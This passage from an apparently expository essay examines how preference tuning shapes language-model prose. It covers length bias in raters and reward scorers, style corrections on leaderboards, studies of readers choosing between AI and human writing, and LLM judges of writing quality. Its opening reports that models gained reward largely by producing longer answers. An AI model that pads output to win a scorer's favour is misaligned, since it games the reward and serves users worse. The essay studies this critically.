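Raters and scorers also tend to favor longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type. Length is probably the closest equivalent in text to saturated color, since longer answers are often better, up to a point. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the gain in score from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They also found that training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model.

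Leaderboards now correct for this. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + c\,d)}}$$

Here d is the difference in style between the answers, such as in length, and c is a weight estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a gap of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining gap is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model, similarly estimates the result at equal length. These corrections make it harder to climb a ranking by padding answers. But they also remove credit for a longer answer that was better because it covered more, so the size of c doesn't show how much of people's preference for longer answers is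 a mistake.

Raters may favor particular words as well. Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write many versions of the same abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but in which one had far more of the words that tuning had made common. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The researchers removed nearly half of them, many for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

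Even a preference this small could matter. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096, and KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of the favored version by e^(0.096/β), which is 2.6 when β is 0.1 and about 120 when β is 0.02. Training against a scorer that learned the preference exactly could therefore produce prose full of such words, even though no rater cared much about them.

However, the preference may not exist. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though each person gave up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its published significance test compares the share with zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily be due to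 chance.

When the version with more of the tuned model's words included "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, raters dislike the word whose use rose most in tuning, at least when they notice it.

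### What readers choose

In an early test of readers' preferences in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts poems by ten English-language poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. People identified the generated poems slightly less often than chance and rated them higher on average. Porter and Machery thought this was because the generated poems were plainer and easier to understand. Their explanation fits a preference for familiar text better than a preference for exaggeration.

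Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and general readers. Writers trained in master's programs in creative writing (MFAs) and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The expert readers were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Both groups compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

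The researchers first tested the models with only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers chose the generated excerpt. The first row is derived from the published odds ratios.

| | Style, trained readers | Quality, trained readers | Style, general readers | Quality, general readers |
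|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on one author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but by less than three to one. The paper reports a six- to eightfold preference because its odds ratios compare the odds of choosing the generated excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. General readers slightly preferred the generated writing for its quality.

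These results resemble those for images, where untrained viewers often chose the generated picture. However, general readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' writing. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. A scorer trained on the general readers' choices would have little consistent signal to learn from, so any small preference they shared, such as one for easy or familiar prose, would make up much of what it learned.

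Fine-tuning on one author involves no preference data. The model learns to continue that author's books, and afterwards even the trained readers preferred its writing. AI detectors also flagged fewer excerpts, with one flagging 97% before fine-tuning and 3% after. So ChatGPT was capable of better writing than it produced before. But fine-tuning also gave it far more of the author's prose to learn from, so we can't attribute the improvement entirely to losing habits from preference training.

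Clichés account for only some of the trained readers' dislike. Before fine-tuning, these readers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently the detector flagged it. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, explained about 16% of this relationship before fine-tuning and almost none afterward. Readers also can't tell from a single excerpt that a name or phrase is overused, just as viewers can't detect diversity collapse from a single image.

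### Scorers of writing quality

Standard text scorers seem to be poor at judging writing quality once obvious differences are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 7 scorers and 14 language models acting as judges on pairs of stories, poems and other creative writing. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of these pairs, both texts in each pair had correct grammar and facts and were about the same length. Eleven professional evaluators rated the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training.

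*Beyond Correctness* reports a 42-percentage-point drop in accuracy and concludes that scorers mostly learn to detect errors. Scorers that write out their reasoning before choosing did much better. A scorer that detects little about style beyond errors, length and formatting can't keep a model's style from drifting. When two phrasings are equally correct, small chance patterns in the scorer's training data could determine which one it rewards.

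Some developers now use a language model with detailed instructions as the scorer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.1 to critique a short story and then score it from 0 to 100. The model's instructions are to have "clear and well-developed taste" but no preference about themes, and to make even differences of one or two points meaningful. Such instructions can't guarantee that the scores reflect good readers' judgments, and a model judging prose may favor its own habits. Comparing scores with expert choices is a better check. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters chose between the two stories in each of 500 pairs and explained their choices, so researchers could test how often a scorer agreed with them.

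### Which features are overdone

Generated prose does contain exaggeration, but many of its best-known habits are cases of diversity collapse, in which the model makes one ordinary choice among many far too often. The name Elara, for example, is no more intense than Anna, and the joke about the fork in the road doesn't exaggerate anything that people like in jokes. A bias toward familiar text predicts this kind of repetition.

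Adjectives, abstract nouns and long words are better candidates for exaggeration because they are more common in generated prose than in human prose. The same is true of hammering hearts, trembling voices and profound feelings. Adding some of these can make a scene more vivid, just as adding some color can improve a dull picture, so the extrapolation argument could apply here too. But the studies of grammar don't show that scorers reward these features, or that readers like more of them than people usually write.

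One result suggests that stock phrases, at least, don't raise a model's score. When Paech and colleagues' method removed 83–92% of Gemma's overused words and phrases, its writing scored between 67.3 and 68.9 out of 100, compared with 67.8 before. If these phrases worked like the red rod, removing them should have lowered the score. But the judge was GPT-5, which may reward different qualities than Gemma's training did, and its instructions emphasized coherence, formatting and repetition.

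The evidence is strongest for length, which is easy to count. Raters often prefer longer answers, training makes answers longer, and rewarding length alone reproduces much of what a learned scorer achieves. The same pattern therefore appears outside images, in scorers unrelated to CLIP or photo contests. It is much less clear for the style that readers complain about.
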